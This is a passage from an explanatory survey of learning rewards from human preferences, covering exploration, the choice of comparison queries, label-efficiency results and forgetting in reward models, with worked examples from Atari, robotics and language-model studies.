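Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*. In *Hero*, extra labels did not help an agent that had no demonstrations. Demonstrations greatly improved the results in all three games and in *Q\*bert*, where an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, brought a significant improvement. Demonstrations made little difference in most of the other games.

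These results are hard to interpret because demonstrations help in two ways. They take the agent to states it would not have found, which makes optimisation easier, and they add those states to the clips, which makes inference easier. The automatic labels help to separate the two effects because they change only the reward model's data. They raised scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Hero*, so the agent's early behaviour had evidently given the reward model too little information. Performance did not change when Ibarz and colleagues also asked for comparisons between two expert clips to cover still more states.

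The clearest damage was in *Private Eye*. The agent first imitated the expert well, but training on a reward model learned from ordinary comparisons then made it much worse. With automatic labels, it recovered and scored higher than an agent trained on the true reward. Wang and colleagues' reduction would not lead us to expect an agent to abandon good behaviour because of a learned reward. But missing coverage may not be the only cause. Points are so rare in *Private Eye* that most pairs of clips are ties, and the automatic labels also supplied comparisons with a clear winner.

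Average scores for the expert and for two agents with demonstrations show how much the learned reward cost in each game:

| Game | Expert | Agent with the true reward | Agent with a learned reward and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| *Hero* | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 |
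| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored far below the expert even with the true reward, so most of the gap comes from difficulty with optimisation. In *Hero*, the agent scored two thirds lower with the learned reward than with the true reward. The comparison favours the true reward because the agent receives it at every step, whereas labels cover only a small fraction of steps.

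In *Seaquest*, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air. The agent never learned to surface in any set-up, but more exploration would not have helped. The failure resembles the one that the 2014 study described with ε-greedy exploration, but these agents had seven expert games to learn from. Ibarz and colleagues attribute it instead to how they handled the end of each game, which they had hidden from the agent and replaced with a small penalty. An agent that stayed down gained more from shooting enemies for longer than it lost through the penalty. The comparisons also did not show how many more points the game awards for bringing divers to the surface.

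Demonstrations can also hurt performance. In *Enduro*, a racing game, the expert played worse than the trained agents, and imitating the expert held them back. In *Breakout*, the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall, so labels that preferred the expert's clips lowered the score. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the training term that favours the expert's actions, *Enduro* improved while *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* got worse, so in those two games the agent still depended on the expert late in training. They also found by accident that blanking out the on-screen score slightly differently in the expert's recordings than on the agent's screen reduced results to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

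### When raters reward partial progress

People can also help an agent explore by preferring clips in which it seems to be making progress. Christiano and colleagues saw this work in *Enduro*. Their learning algorithm, A3C, rarely overtook another car by random exploration, so it learned little from the true score or from synthetic labels. Human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback beat the one trained on the true score.

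In the study by Ibarz and colleagues, human raters of exploration-heavy games preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the raters also penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Standing still avoids that penalty but also prevents the agent from finding the key.

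The instructions are unlikely to explain the difference, since Ibarz and colleagues also told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clips. The learning algorithm explains part of it. With synthetic labels and no demonstrations, DQN scored 1,600 in *Enduro*, while A3C scored 0. Human raters in the earlier study had therefore made up for A3C's weak exploration, but raised its score only to about DQN's level. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN and found that human and synthetic labels both produced accurate reward models in *Enduro*, so the pits they describe occurred in other games.

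The structure of the games probably explains more. Return to the column of five squares and let a rater give a small bonus b for every move towards the goal, with no deduction for moving away. An agent just above the goal can finish and collect 1 + b. It can also step back and forth for ever, which with a discount factor of 0.9 is worth

$$\frac{0.9\,b}{1-0.81} \approx 4.7\,b$$

Stepping back and forth earns more reward than reaching the goal once b, the bonus for moving closer, exceeds about 0.27. With a discount factor of 0.99, which the Atari agents used, a bonus of about 0.02 is enough. If the rater deducts as much for moving away as they add for moving closer, the agent no longer gains by stepping back and forth.

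The raters' instructions for *Enduro* included such a deduction: pass as many cars as you can, and don't get passed. An agent that fell back to overtake the same car again would lose what it had gained. Partial progress in *Enduro* also earns points, because they accrue in proportion to speed, whereas heading for a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* earns nothing unless the agent climbs it and carries on. Christiano and colleagues report another case that fits this explanation. They asked raters to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot stood upright, and the robot learned better than it did from synthetic labels. Standing upright is useful at every moment of walking, and the robot can't earn more by falling over and getting up again.

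This explanation is plausible but untested. Christiano and colleagues did not try any of the three exploration-heavy games, Ibarz and colleagues gave human labels only to agents that also had demonstrations, and each study ran each game and schedule only once with human raters. The two studies do establish that raters respond to an agent that is stuck. Their answers then describe what they think the agent should try next, and a reward model that treats those answers as statements of what they ultimately want will be wrong. Poor exploration can therefore distort the inferred reward even for behaviour that people have seen.

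### Coverage without a competent policy

If people can judge only what the agent does, one remedy is to show them things it has not done. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that works as follows:

1. An agent moves at random, and a generative model learns from its experience which states are possible and how they follow one another.
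2. The system uses this model to invent behaviour, such as sequences that several reward models score differently, that seem very good or very bad, or that differ from everything so far.
3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models train on the labels, and the system invents new behaviour.
4. Once the rewards have settled, an agent plans its actions to maximise them.

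One experiment by Reddy and colleagues isolates the effect of coverage. In a flat square world, the training agent starts in the lower left corner, close to the goal, and a trap lies in the upper right. The agent has no reason to go near the trap, so reward models trained on its real behaviour did not recognise it. They also predicted that continuing up and to the right, past the goal, was good. When they were tested with the agent starting in the upper right corner, it never reached the goal and fell into the trap 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent avoided the trap, although no agent had entered it while the reward model was training. The training task posed no exploration problem, but the reward models trained on real behaviour lacked information about places that a good policy had no need to visit.

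The simulated users in these experiments never made mistakes. The square world was also unusually convenient because any pair of coordinates is a valid position, so the system could ask about the trap without knowing how to reach it. Reddy and colleagues set up this world as a check on the method, and did not expect the method to succeed there if the invented behaviour had to follow the learned rules of movement. In a test with handwritten digits, the training environment contained only 5 to 9, but the generative model had trained on all ten digits. In a car-racing game, where strange images are hard for people to judge, realistic sequences worked best. A generative model that has only seen random play in *Montezuma's Revenge* could hardly invent the later rooms, so whoever collects its training data still faces the exploration problem.

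Exploration bonuses can also draw on people's judgements. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave simulated robot arms a bonus for positions that are common in the preference data but rare in the agent's recent experience. They added this bonus and a new way of choosing clips to an existing preference-learning method. Average success on six tasks, such as opening doors and windows, rose from 54% to 97%. With a bonus for states where reward models disagree instead, the existing method reached 70%. A scripted teacher gave the labels. Because *SENIOR* changes both exploration and the choice of clips, these figures do not measure the effect of exploration alone. Its bonus is smallest where there are no preference data, so it brings the agent back to promising places that people have judged. A bonus for disagreement can send the agent to places where people's wishes are still unknown.

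### Language models start with most of the coverage

A chatbot starts from a base model that already writes fluently, so even its first responses give people something sensible to compare. The remaining exploration problem is finding good responses that the base model almost never writes.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a *coverage coefficient*, the largest factor by which the ideal policy π\* raises the probability of any response over the base model:

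$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

C is roughly the number of responses we would have to sample from the base model to get a very good one by chance. If the ideal policy writes a certain correct proof half the time and the base model writes it once in two million attempts, C is at least a million.

The KL penalty limits how much training can favor any one response. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy can make a response at most exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a response that the base model writes once in a billion attempts can reach at most about one in 45,000, however good it is. A developer who wants more novel responses has to lower β and rely more heavily on the reward model.

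Foster and colleagues separately count the judgements an algorithm needs and the responses it draws from the model, which is their measure of computation. Common methods explore passively. They sample responses from the current model, get feedback and update. One such method, Online DPO, can need on the order of C judgements, or exp(R/β) if that is lower. Algorithms that actively look for informative responses need far fewer. For the simplified models in the paper, a known algorithm needs a number of judgements that grows with the square of the number of features and does not depend on C, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

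The paper's main theorem shows that computation cannot overcome the base model's limits. When the number of features is large, any algorithm in the paper's framework must either ask for feedback on a sizeable share of all possible responses or draw roughly as many samples as C or a similar exponential ceiling requires. In the proof, one excellent response is hidden among many poor ones. The algorithm has no information about where it is, so it must either search blindly through the possible policies or sample from the base model until the response appears.

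Human judgements are usually scarcer than computation, so Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses more computation to reduce the number of judgements needed. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and asks for feedback only when a pair differs in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. More sampling therefore improves coverage without requiring more judgements. They also prove that changing the training objective alone cannot achieve this efficiently, and that under a further assumption, exploring token by token needs much less computation. For example, if the base model gets each token of a 20-token response right half the time, it writes the whole response about once in a million attempts, even though each token is easy to find.

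These results concern models in which only the last layer changes, and the lower bound describes a worst case, so they don't show whether a real training run will find responses that its base model almost never produces. A real task may offer clues that the hidden response lacks, such as partly correct proofs that earn some reward and lead towards complete ones. Foster and colleagues write that little is understood about which properties a base model needs for new behaviour to emerge. They also cite several studies in which existing models already covered the tasks of interest well.

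Their framework assumes that whoever provides the feedback scores each queried response correctly on average. This is realistic when a program checks a mathematical answer, because the program rewards a rare correct response the first time it appears. In RLHF, a reward model usually scores the response instead. If people have never compared similar responses, the reward model may give a low score to a response they would have preferred, and the policy will then learn to avoid it.

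## Which behaviours should people be asked to compare?

People can judge only a small share of what an agent does, so a system that learns from their feedback has to choose which pairs of clips or responses to show them. Deep reinforcement learning already requires exploration to find behaviour with a high return. Choosing comparisons, called *queries*, that reduce the system's uncertainty about the reward is a second exploration problem.

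The columns of squares show how much the need to explore can differ from the need to query people. In the column of five squares, an agent that moves at random soon visits every square and has nothing left to explore, but if nobody has judged its behaviour yet, the reward is still completely unknown. In the column of 101 squares, people may already have made it clear that they want the agent at the far end. Another query would then add nothing, but the agent would still have to find its way there.

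The two aims agree when behaviour is unfamiliar and might be excellent, because trying it may raise the return and gives people something informative to judge. They conflict when behaviour is certainly bad but the system is unsure how bad. Finding out improves the reward model but doesn't help the agent choose what to do.

### Doubt in the model and disagreement among people

Suppose a system has trained three reward models on the same judgements, starting from different random weights. Each predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first clip of a pair. For one pair, all three predict 0.5. For another, they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both sets average 0.5, so a system that kept only the average would treat the two pairs alike.

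Asking about the pair with identical predictions can't show which model is right, because the models agree on how likely each answer is. For the other pair, a choice of the first clip is nine times as likely under the third model as under the first. If the three models were equally credible beforehand, their probabilities after that answer are 7%, 33% and 60% by Bayes' rule. On average, one answer about this pair gives 0.35 bits of information about which model is right.

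Uncertainty that more data can remove is called *epistemic*. When well-trained models all predict 0.5, the remaining uncertainty usually comes from people disagreeing or being indifferent, and further answers only confirm the split. Suppose two raters get the same query. If the models all predict 0.5, the raters give the same answer half the time. If the models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of matching answers is 0.71, because two of the three models predict that most people will agree.

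Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used joint predictions of this kind to check their uncertainty estimates. A single reward model and a group of ten predicted individual answers about equally well, but the group was much better at predicting answers jointly. The study's simulated rater gave the same answer twice 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to about a three-to-one split on a typical pair. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret this inconsistency mainly as disagreement between people, since one person is unlikely to contradict themselves on the same query.

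Identical predictions can also be misleading, because networks with similar training may extrapolate in the same way to behaviour that nobody has judged. A common precaution is to keep each network near its own random starting weights, so that predictions differ until there is enough data to make them agree.

### Early results with disagreement

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs of clips people would compare by how much reward models disagreed about them. They trained three models, each on a random sample of the judgements, and drew ten times as many pairs as people would judge. They then showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions had the highest variance.

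Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which their reward models disagreed, but in some tasks, randomly chosen pairs led to better performance when a synthetic oracle made the comparisons. They call their method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer was worth to the agent. Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting clips by disagreement did no better than uniform sampling and slowed updates to the reward model, so they chose clips at random in their nine Atari games.

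Neither study established why. Three networks give a noisy estimate of variance, and the pairs in a batch that the networks disagree on most may be very similar, so people answer nearly the same query several times. Better selection also can't produce clips of behaviour the agent never reaches, such as picking up the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Information that doesn't help find the best answer

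Dwaracherla and colleagues had more success with language models. For each prompt, the small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and an algorithm picked two of them for comparison. Their reward model consisted of ten small networks on top of the frozen language model.

One algorithm, *infomax*, works much like the method of Christiano and colleagues. It calculates each network's preference prediction for every pair of responses and picks the pair with the highest variance. Another, *double Thompson sampling*, looks for two responses that might each be the best:

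1. Draw one of the ten networks at random and take the response with its highest score.
2. Draw a network again and take its highest-scoring response. If it is the same response, repeat the draw, up to 30 times.
3. If no different response turns up, take the second one at random.

Thompson sampling dates from 1933. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes the general idea as drawing one plausible hypothesis and acting as if it were true. An agent that does this tries each option with about the same probability that it assigns to that option being the best.

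A small example shows how the two algorithms differ. Suppose there are only three networks, and they give four responses these scores:

| Response | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The predictions differ most for C against D, where the probability that a person prefers C is 0.98, 0.50 or 0.02, depending on the network. Infomax therefore selects this pair, although no network ranks C or D first. For A against B, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.27. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B because they are the only behaviours that any network ranks first.

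In the experiments, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which did best overall. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept choosing informative queries whether or not they helped to find good responses. *Passive* sampling compares two random responses, and double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many queries to match its performance after 30,000.

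They also tested *Boltzmann exploration*, which tends to choose responses with high predicted reward but has no estimate of uncertainty. For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Under both methods, the reward model at times predicted a higher reward for the worse response. With double Thompson sampling, the better response remained a plausible winner and the prediction recovered, but with Boltzmann exploration the prediction stayed wrong.

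To test a reward model, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 new responses, took the one with the highest predicted reward, and had the simulated rater compare it with an ordinary response. They never trained the language model, so the differences between algorithms came from the reward models. This is good evidence that a poor choice of queries is a difficulty of inference.

The test favours algorithms that concentrate on the best responses, because it measures nothing else. In the square world of Reddy and colleagues, the agent had no use for knowledge of the trap in training, but needed it once it started somewhere else. Double Thompson sampling would rarely select such a trap for comparison unless one of its networks wrongly rated it the best place to go. The algorithm is well suited to catching responses that some network overrates, which a policy might otherwise exploit,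 but it will hardly ever show raters a response that every network underrates.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) combines the two aims with an adjustable weight. The method chooses one candidate by Thompson sampling and its rival by a score that combines how strong the rival looks with how uncertain the comparison is. On a two-dimensional optimisation problem, weighting the two equally took the fewest comparisons to find the optimum. That problem is far smaller than a language model's, but the result is consistent with infomax starting well and falling behind later.

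### When optimism leads to the wrong comparison

Wang and colleagues apply their theorem to algorithms that explore by *optimism*, which means acting on the most favourable assumption about the reward that the data still allow. This works well with ordinary rewards because the agent either receives the reward it assumed or learns that it was too optimistic. When the feedback is a comparison, the agent can test its assumption only if the comparison includes the right alternative.

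Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that existing optimistic methods can choose comparisons poorly for a very long time. They begin with the VPO algorithm, which collects a comparison between two responses from the current policy in each round. It then fits a reward that both explains the judgements so far and makes the best available policy score as high as possible relative to a fixed baseline. The baseline is necessary because comparisons don't determine the reward's overall level.

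Their counterexample has three possible responses. Response A has a true reward of 1, B and C have 0, and the baseline always gives A. The algorithm fails as follows:

1. The starting policy chooses uniformly, so with a probability of 4/9 the first query compares only B and C, or one of them with itself.
2. Nothing is yet known about how B and C compare with A, so the optimistic fit gives at least one of them a far higher reward than A.
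3. The policy now almost never produces A, and the next query again leaves it out.

The system is uncertain about how B and C compare with A, which is what it needs to learn, but its queries only reveal how B compares with C. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty has a weight of β = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for about 11,000 rounds. The number of such rounds grows exponentially as β shrinks.

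One fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the baseline. Li and Yan show that two further methods, XPO and SELM, can be understood this way, with the starting model as the baseline. This approach fails if the starting model mostly writes poor responses. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 8, and a poor one has a reward of 0. The poor response beats the best one about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second best about once in 3,000, so thousands of comparisons against the poor response may not reveal which good one is better. If the two good responses were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

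Li and Yan's remedy is to let the baseline improve together with the policy. Each query compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the opponent gets better over time and the outcome stays uncertain enough to be informative. They prove a bound on *regret*, which is the total amount by which the policies used during learning fall short of the best one. For T rounds, the regret grows in proportion to

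$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that don't depend on T. With β = 0.1 the exponent is about 0.52, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce the average shortfall per round to about a ninth. None of the other factors is exponential, which Li and Yan believe is a first for online feedback.

The guarantee covers a fixed list of responses without prompts. Without a KL penalty, the bound contains the square of the number of responses, and a language model can write astronomically many. The lower bounds also treat each response separately. In a real reward model, a judgement about responses B and C can change the prediction for response A, because all three share features. The counterexamples prove that long failures are possible, but they don't show how often these failures occur in language models.

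### Measuring what past comparisons have covered

If responses share features, a system can keep track of which differences people have already judged. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the weights from all judgements so far.
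2. Draw random weights around the estimate, with more spread for features that past comparisons have covered poorly.
3. Train a policy on the reward with these random weights.
4. Compare one episode from this policy with one from the previous policy.

This is Thompson sampling again, and it pairs the new policy with the previous one, as Li and Yan also proposed a few months later. A second variant draws the weights around zero, so they reflect only the system's uncertainty. Its policies may be terrible during learning, but the final policy's shortfall still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The first variant makes more sense for a robot learning in someone's kitchen, where every bad attempt matters, while the second is suited to a simulator, where only the final policy matters. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether a single algorithm could achieve both aims.

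Another version of the method reduces the work people have to do. It first collects a large batch of episode pairs, then uses *D-optimal design* to choose which ones people compare. It keeps a matrix V that records how much past comparisons have covered each feature, and picks the pair that most increases V's determinant. Suppose V has entries of 10 for speed and 1 for smoothness on its diagonal, and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 10. A pair that differs by one unit of speed would raise the determinant to 11, while a pair that differs by one unit of smoothness would raise it to 20, so the algorithm chooses the pair that differs in smoothness.

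In theory, this doesn't reduce the number of queries in the worst case. In a test where an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, the version with D-optimal design performed best and needed far fewer queries than the others. However, the task is easy, and the labels came from its built-in reward. Step 3 also assumes a learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. If the random weights favour behaviour that the agent can't learn, nobody gets to judge that behaviour, so optimisation problems can still prevent the most useful query.

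Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same kind of matrix for language models. They represent each response by features from the model's last layer, and let ψ be the difference between the features of two responses. The pair then gets a bonus of

$$b = \gamma\,\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

where γ sets the strength of the bonus and is not a discount factor here. If n past comparisons have covered exactly this difference, the bonus shrinks roughly like 1/√n. It has the same form as the visit-count bonus in Atari games, except that it counts judged differences instead of visited states. Their method, DEPO, adds the bonus to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

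DEPO's gains on general prompts were modest. An existing reward model supplied the preferences, and after three rounds of training DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons on prompts like those in training. DPO won 72.5%, XPO 72.9% and a more recent method, POPO, 73.2%. Doubling the weight of the exploration term lowered DEPO's win rate to 72.4%. The gains were larger in programming, where test cases decided which of two programs was better. DEPO solved 18.8% of medium problems, and the next best method solved 15.2%. With the default settings, a typical bonus is only about 0.02, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 50.5%, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the bonus.

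In one test, Zhang and colleagues found that drawing both responses from the current policy worked better than pairing a response from the previous policy with one from the starting model. This agrees with Li and Yan's warning about a fixed, weak opponent. It also shows that drawing both responses from the current policy can work well in practice, although it fails in Li and Yan's three-response example. Zhang and colleagues did not test the pairing that Li and Yan recommend.

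The regret bounds don't show which method is better. Zhang and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly with the number of features if queries keep covering all of them, but their bound still contains a factor exponential in the scale of the reward. Li and Yan avoid an exponential factor, but only for separate responses without shared features.

### A tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold gain

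*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in labels. Its algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. The paper comes from a Google DeepMind team, several of whom also wrote the 2024 work. According to its review, earlier studies of active exploration reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

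The policy was a version of Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters. Training repeats these steps:

1. For each of 64 prompts, the current policy writes 16 responses.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, 100 variants of the reward model predict the preference. The system queries the pair with the highest variance.
3. The reward model and its variants train on the 64 answers.
4. The policy trains on the updated reward model, and the next batch begins.

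The 100 variants would take a lot of compute as separate networks. Asghari and colleagues use an *epistemic neural network*, in which the variants share one large network and an extra input selects between them. Each variant adds the outputs of two small networks to the large network's prediction. One small network has random weights that never change, while the other trains on the judgements. Where there are enough data, the trained network can compensate for the random one. Elsewhere the random outputs still affect the predictions, so the variants disagree, which is similar to how random network distillation detects unfamiliar screens. All the variants together add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

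One prompt asked whether a remark about water intake was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a preference between those would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater's choice shows which reading they think is right.

The algorithm also needed a small change to policy training. If the reward model predicts that a response beats its rival 70% of the time, the usual training signal is +0.2 for the response and −0.2 for the rival. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number to both, which they call an *affirmative nudge*. With a nudge of 0.05, for example, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier policy avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

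The tenfold gain is therefore not due to exploration alone. Asghari and colleagues compared four versions:

| Version | Source of the responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random |
| Periodic | Policy retrained after every 400 batches | Random |
| Online | Policy updated after every batch | Random |
| Information-directed | Policy updated after every batch | Highest variance |

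All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed version did best. Comparing it with the online version isolates the effect of using uncertainty fairly well. Its reward model also has a larger output network, but the larger network did not help the other versions. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration each bring very large gains. A version that trained the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, did only somewhat better than offline training.

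Picking the highest variance worked well here, although infomax uses the same rule and fell behind in 2024, probably because the candidates came from a different source. In the earlier study they always came from the unchanged Gemini Nano, so infomax could keep selecting poor responses. Here they came from a policy that improved after every batch and produced fewer poor responses, which would keep the comparisons close to good behaviour. This explanation is a conjecture, because Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling.

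The thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of each method and extended it:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. On these curves, their algorithm with one million labels matches offline RLHF with one billion. The offline runs used at most 200,000 labels, so the curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. The estimate also depends on both methods eventually winning every comparison. In the 2024 study, every method's win rate levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. Training those reward models on only the latest 3,200 judgements may also have contributed. If offline RLHF levels off below the win rate their algorithm reaches with one million labels, it could not match that rate with any number of labels, and the ratio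 would be meaningless.

No person answered a query in either Google DeepMind study. In the 2026 experiments, the labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, which also judged the final policies. It is much larger than the model trained on its labels, so its preferences were not trivial to learn. But its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learning algorithm assumes. Real raters may make more mistakes on long or technical responses, and pairs of such responses could be the ones on which the predictions differ most. The advantage over random queries would then be smaller than it is with a simulator.

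## Do reward models forget earlier human judgements?

Reward models often keep training as new judgements come in, so catastrophic forgetting could damage the inferred reward as well as the policy. Choosing informative comparisons is of little use if the reward model later forgets what it learned from them. The damage depends largely on whether the developers still have the old judgements.

### How new judgements overwrite old ones

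Suppose a reward model scores clips of a robot arm using only two weights. It multiplies one weight by how far the arm closes a drawer and the other by how far to the right the arm is, then adds the results. After some early judgements, the weights are 2 and 0. If two clips differ by one unit of closing, the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the person prefers the clip with the more closed drawer, which the person did choose.

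Now the person prefers a clip in which the arm is two units further right but closes the drawer one unit less. The model had given this choice a probability of 0.12. One training step (gradient descent with a learning rate of 1) moves the weight on closing to 1.12 and the weight on rightward position to 1.76. This raises the probability of the new choice to 0.92 but lowers that of the old one to 0.75. After about 600 steps on this single judgement, the weight on closing reaches zero, even though the person still wants the drawer closed and it just happened to be less closed in the clip they preferred.

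The same thing happens in large networks. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the loss on the old and the new judgements. A small training step on the new ones changes the loss on the old ones by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the new judgements improve the old predictions too. If they conflict, the product is negative and the old loss rises. Each weight in a large network affects predictions for many different clips, so even unrelated judgements can conflict.

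A table with a separate entry for each state avoids accidental conflicts, but it still forgets when two tasks need different numbers in the same entry. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained agents with such tables to find short routes to a goal, gave them a second task of the same kind, then retested them on the first. Forgetting varied widely over a hundred trials, and Graham found no significant effect of task similarity. If a person's old and new judgements of the same behaviour contradict each other, a reward model cannot fit both, however it stores them.

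Supervised learning usually limits forgetting by shuffling a fixed dataset, which mixes old and new examples. In reinforcement learning, the data depends on the agent's policy. Once an agent learns to avoid a ledge, it stops falling, so its network no longer trains on falls and can forget what it learned from them. A reward model trained only on the agent's latest clips can forget earlier human judgements for the same reason.

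### Remedies, and a different problem

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored old data into the new training data. In the drawer example, the weight on closing would rise again each time the old judgement reappeared in training.

Another remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old data. A common version, elastic weight consolidation, adds this term to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

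Here w* are the weights after the old training, F measures how sensitive the old predictions are to each weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, F is about 0.105 for the closing weight and zero for the other, so the model can freely learn about the arm's position. The penalty needs no old data once F is known, but F describes the old predictions well only while the weights stay close to w*.

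*Orthogonal gradient descent* changes the training step itself. If the new gradient conflicts with the old one, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\; g_{\text{old}}$$

In the example, the closing weight stays at 2 and the other rises to 1.76. The old choice's probability stays at 0.88, while the new choice's reaches 0.82 instead of 0.92. Developers can also freeze the old weights and put everything new into a separate module.

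*Loss of plasticity* is a different problem, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. A reward model with this problem stays bad at predicting new judgements, rather than getting worse at predicting old ones. Some of its units may output zero for every input and stop receiving gradients, or its weights may have grown so large that ordinary updates have little effect. Restarting from fresh weights restores plasticity but erases everything the network has learned, so it works only if developers have kept the old judgements to retrain on.

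### Keeping the judgements

The Atari system of Ibarz and colleagues kept every human or synthetic judgement for its reward model. Its policy learned from a store of fixed size, which dropped the agent's oldest experience once it was full but always kept the expert's moves. Keeping all the data takes much less storage for the reward model than for the policy. At one byte per pixel, the clips for all 6,800 judgements take up at most about 2.4 gigabytes, while the agent's 50 million steps would take up about 350 gigabytes.

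In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so a run with 5,500 labels ended without the oldest 2,500. They dropped old labels because the agent's behaviour keeps changing and new labels have little influence in a large pool. If 50 new labels join 5,000 old ones and training draws from them evenly, only about 1% of the examples are new. Replaying every label therefore helps the reward model retain what it learned earlier, but makes it slower to correct errors about the agent's latest behaviour. Their ablations don't include a run that kept every label, so it is unclear whether dropping the old ones did any harm.

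Storing only part of the earlier data may be enough. *COPR* (2023), a method for training language models on a series of preference tasks, keeps about 1% of the earlier data and mixes it with the data for each new task.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what old judgements are worth. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the whole cycle: they collect judgements on the latest policy's responses, train a reward model and then train a policy on it. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with small language models and collected judgements on 1,000 prompts in each round. A much larger reward model took the place of human raters and also provided the true score. They compared three ways of choosing the training data:

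- only the judgements from the latest round
- all judgements so far
- a sample from all rounds, with the total held constant

Using all the judgements gave the best true scores, especially when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting model. The constant-sized sample did only slightly better than the latest judgements alone. These two options used the same number of judgements, so the old ones seem to have had little special value, and pooling probably helped mostly by adding data. All three options did much better than a single round. When the policy moved very far from its starting model, its true score fell below zero after one round but stayed positive after four.

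Wolf and colleagues started each reward model from the same base network, so this experiment tests the effect of discarding earlier judgements, not whether new training overwrites old knowledge. In this comparison, the policy also returned to its starting model every round, so it began by writing responses like those judged in the first round. A reward model trained only on the latest judgements still scored these responses well enough to be useful.

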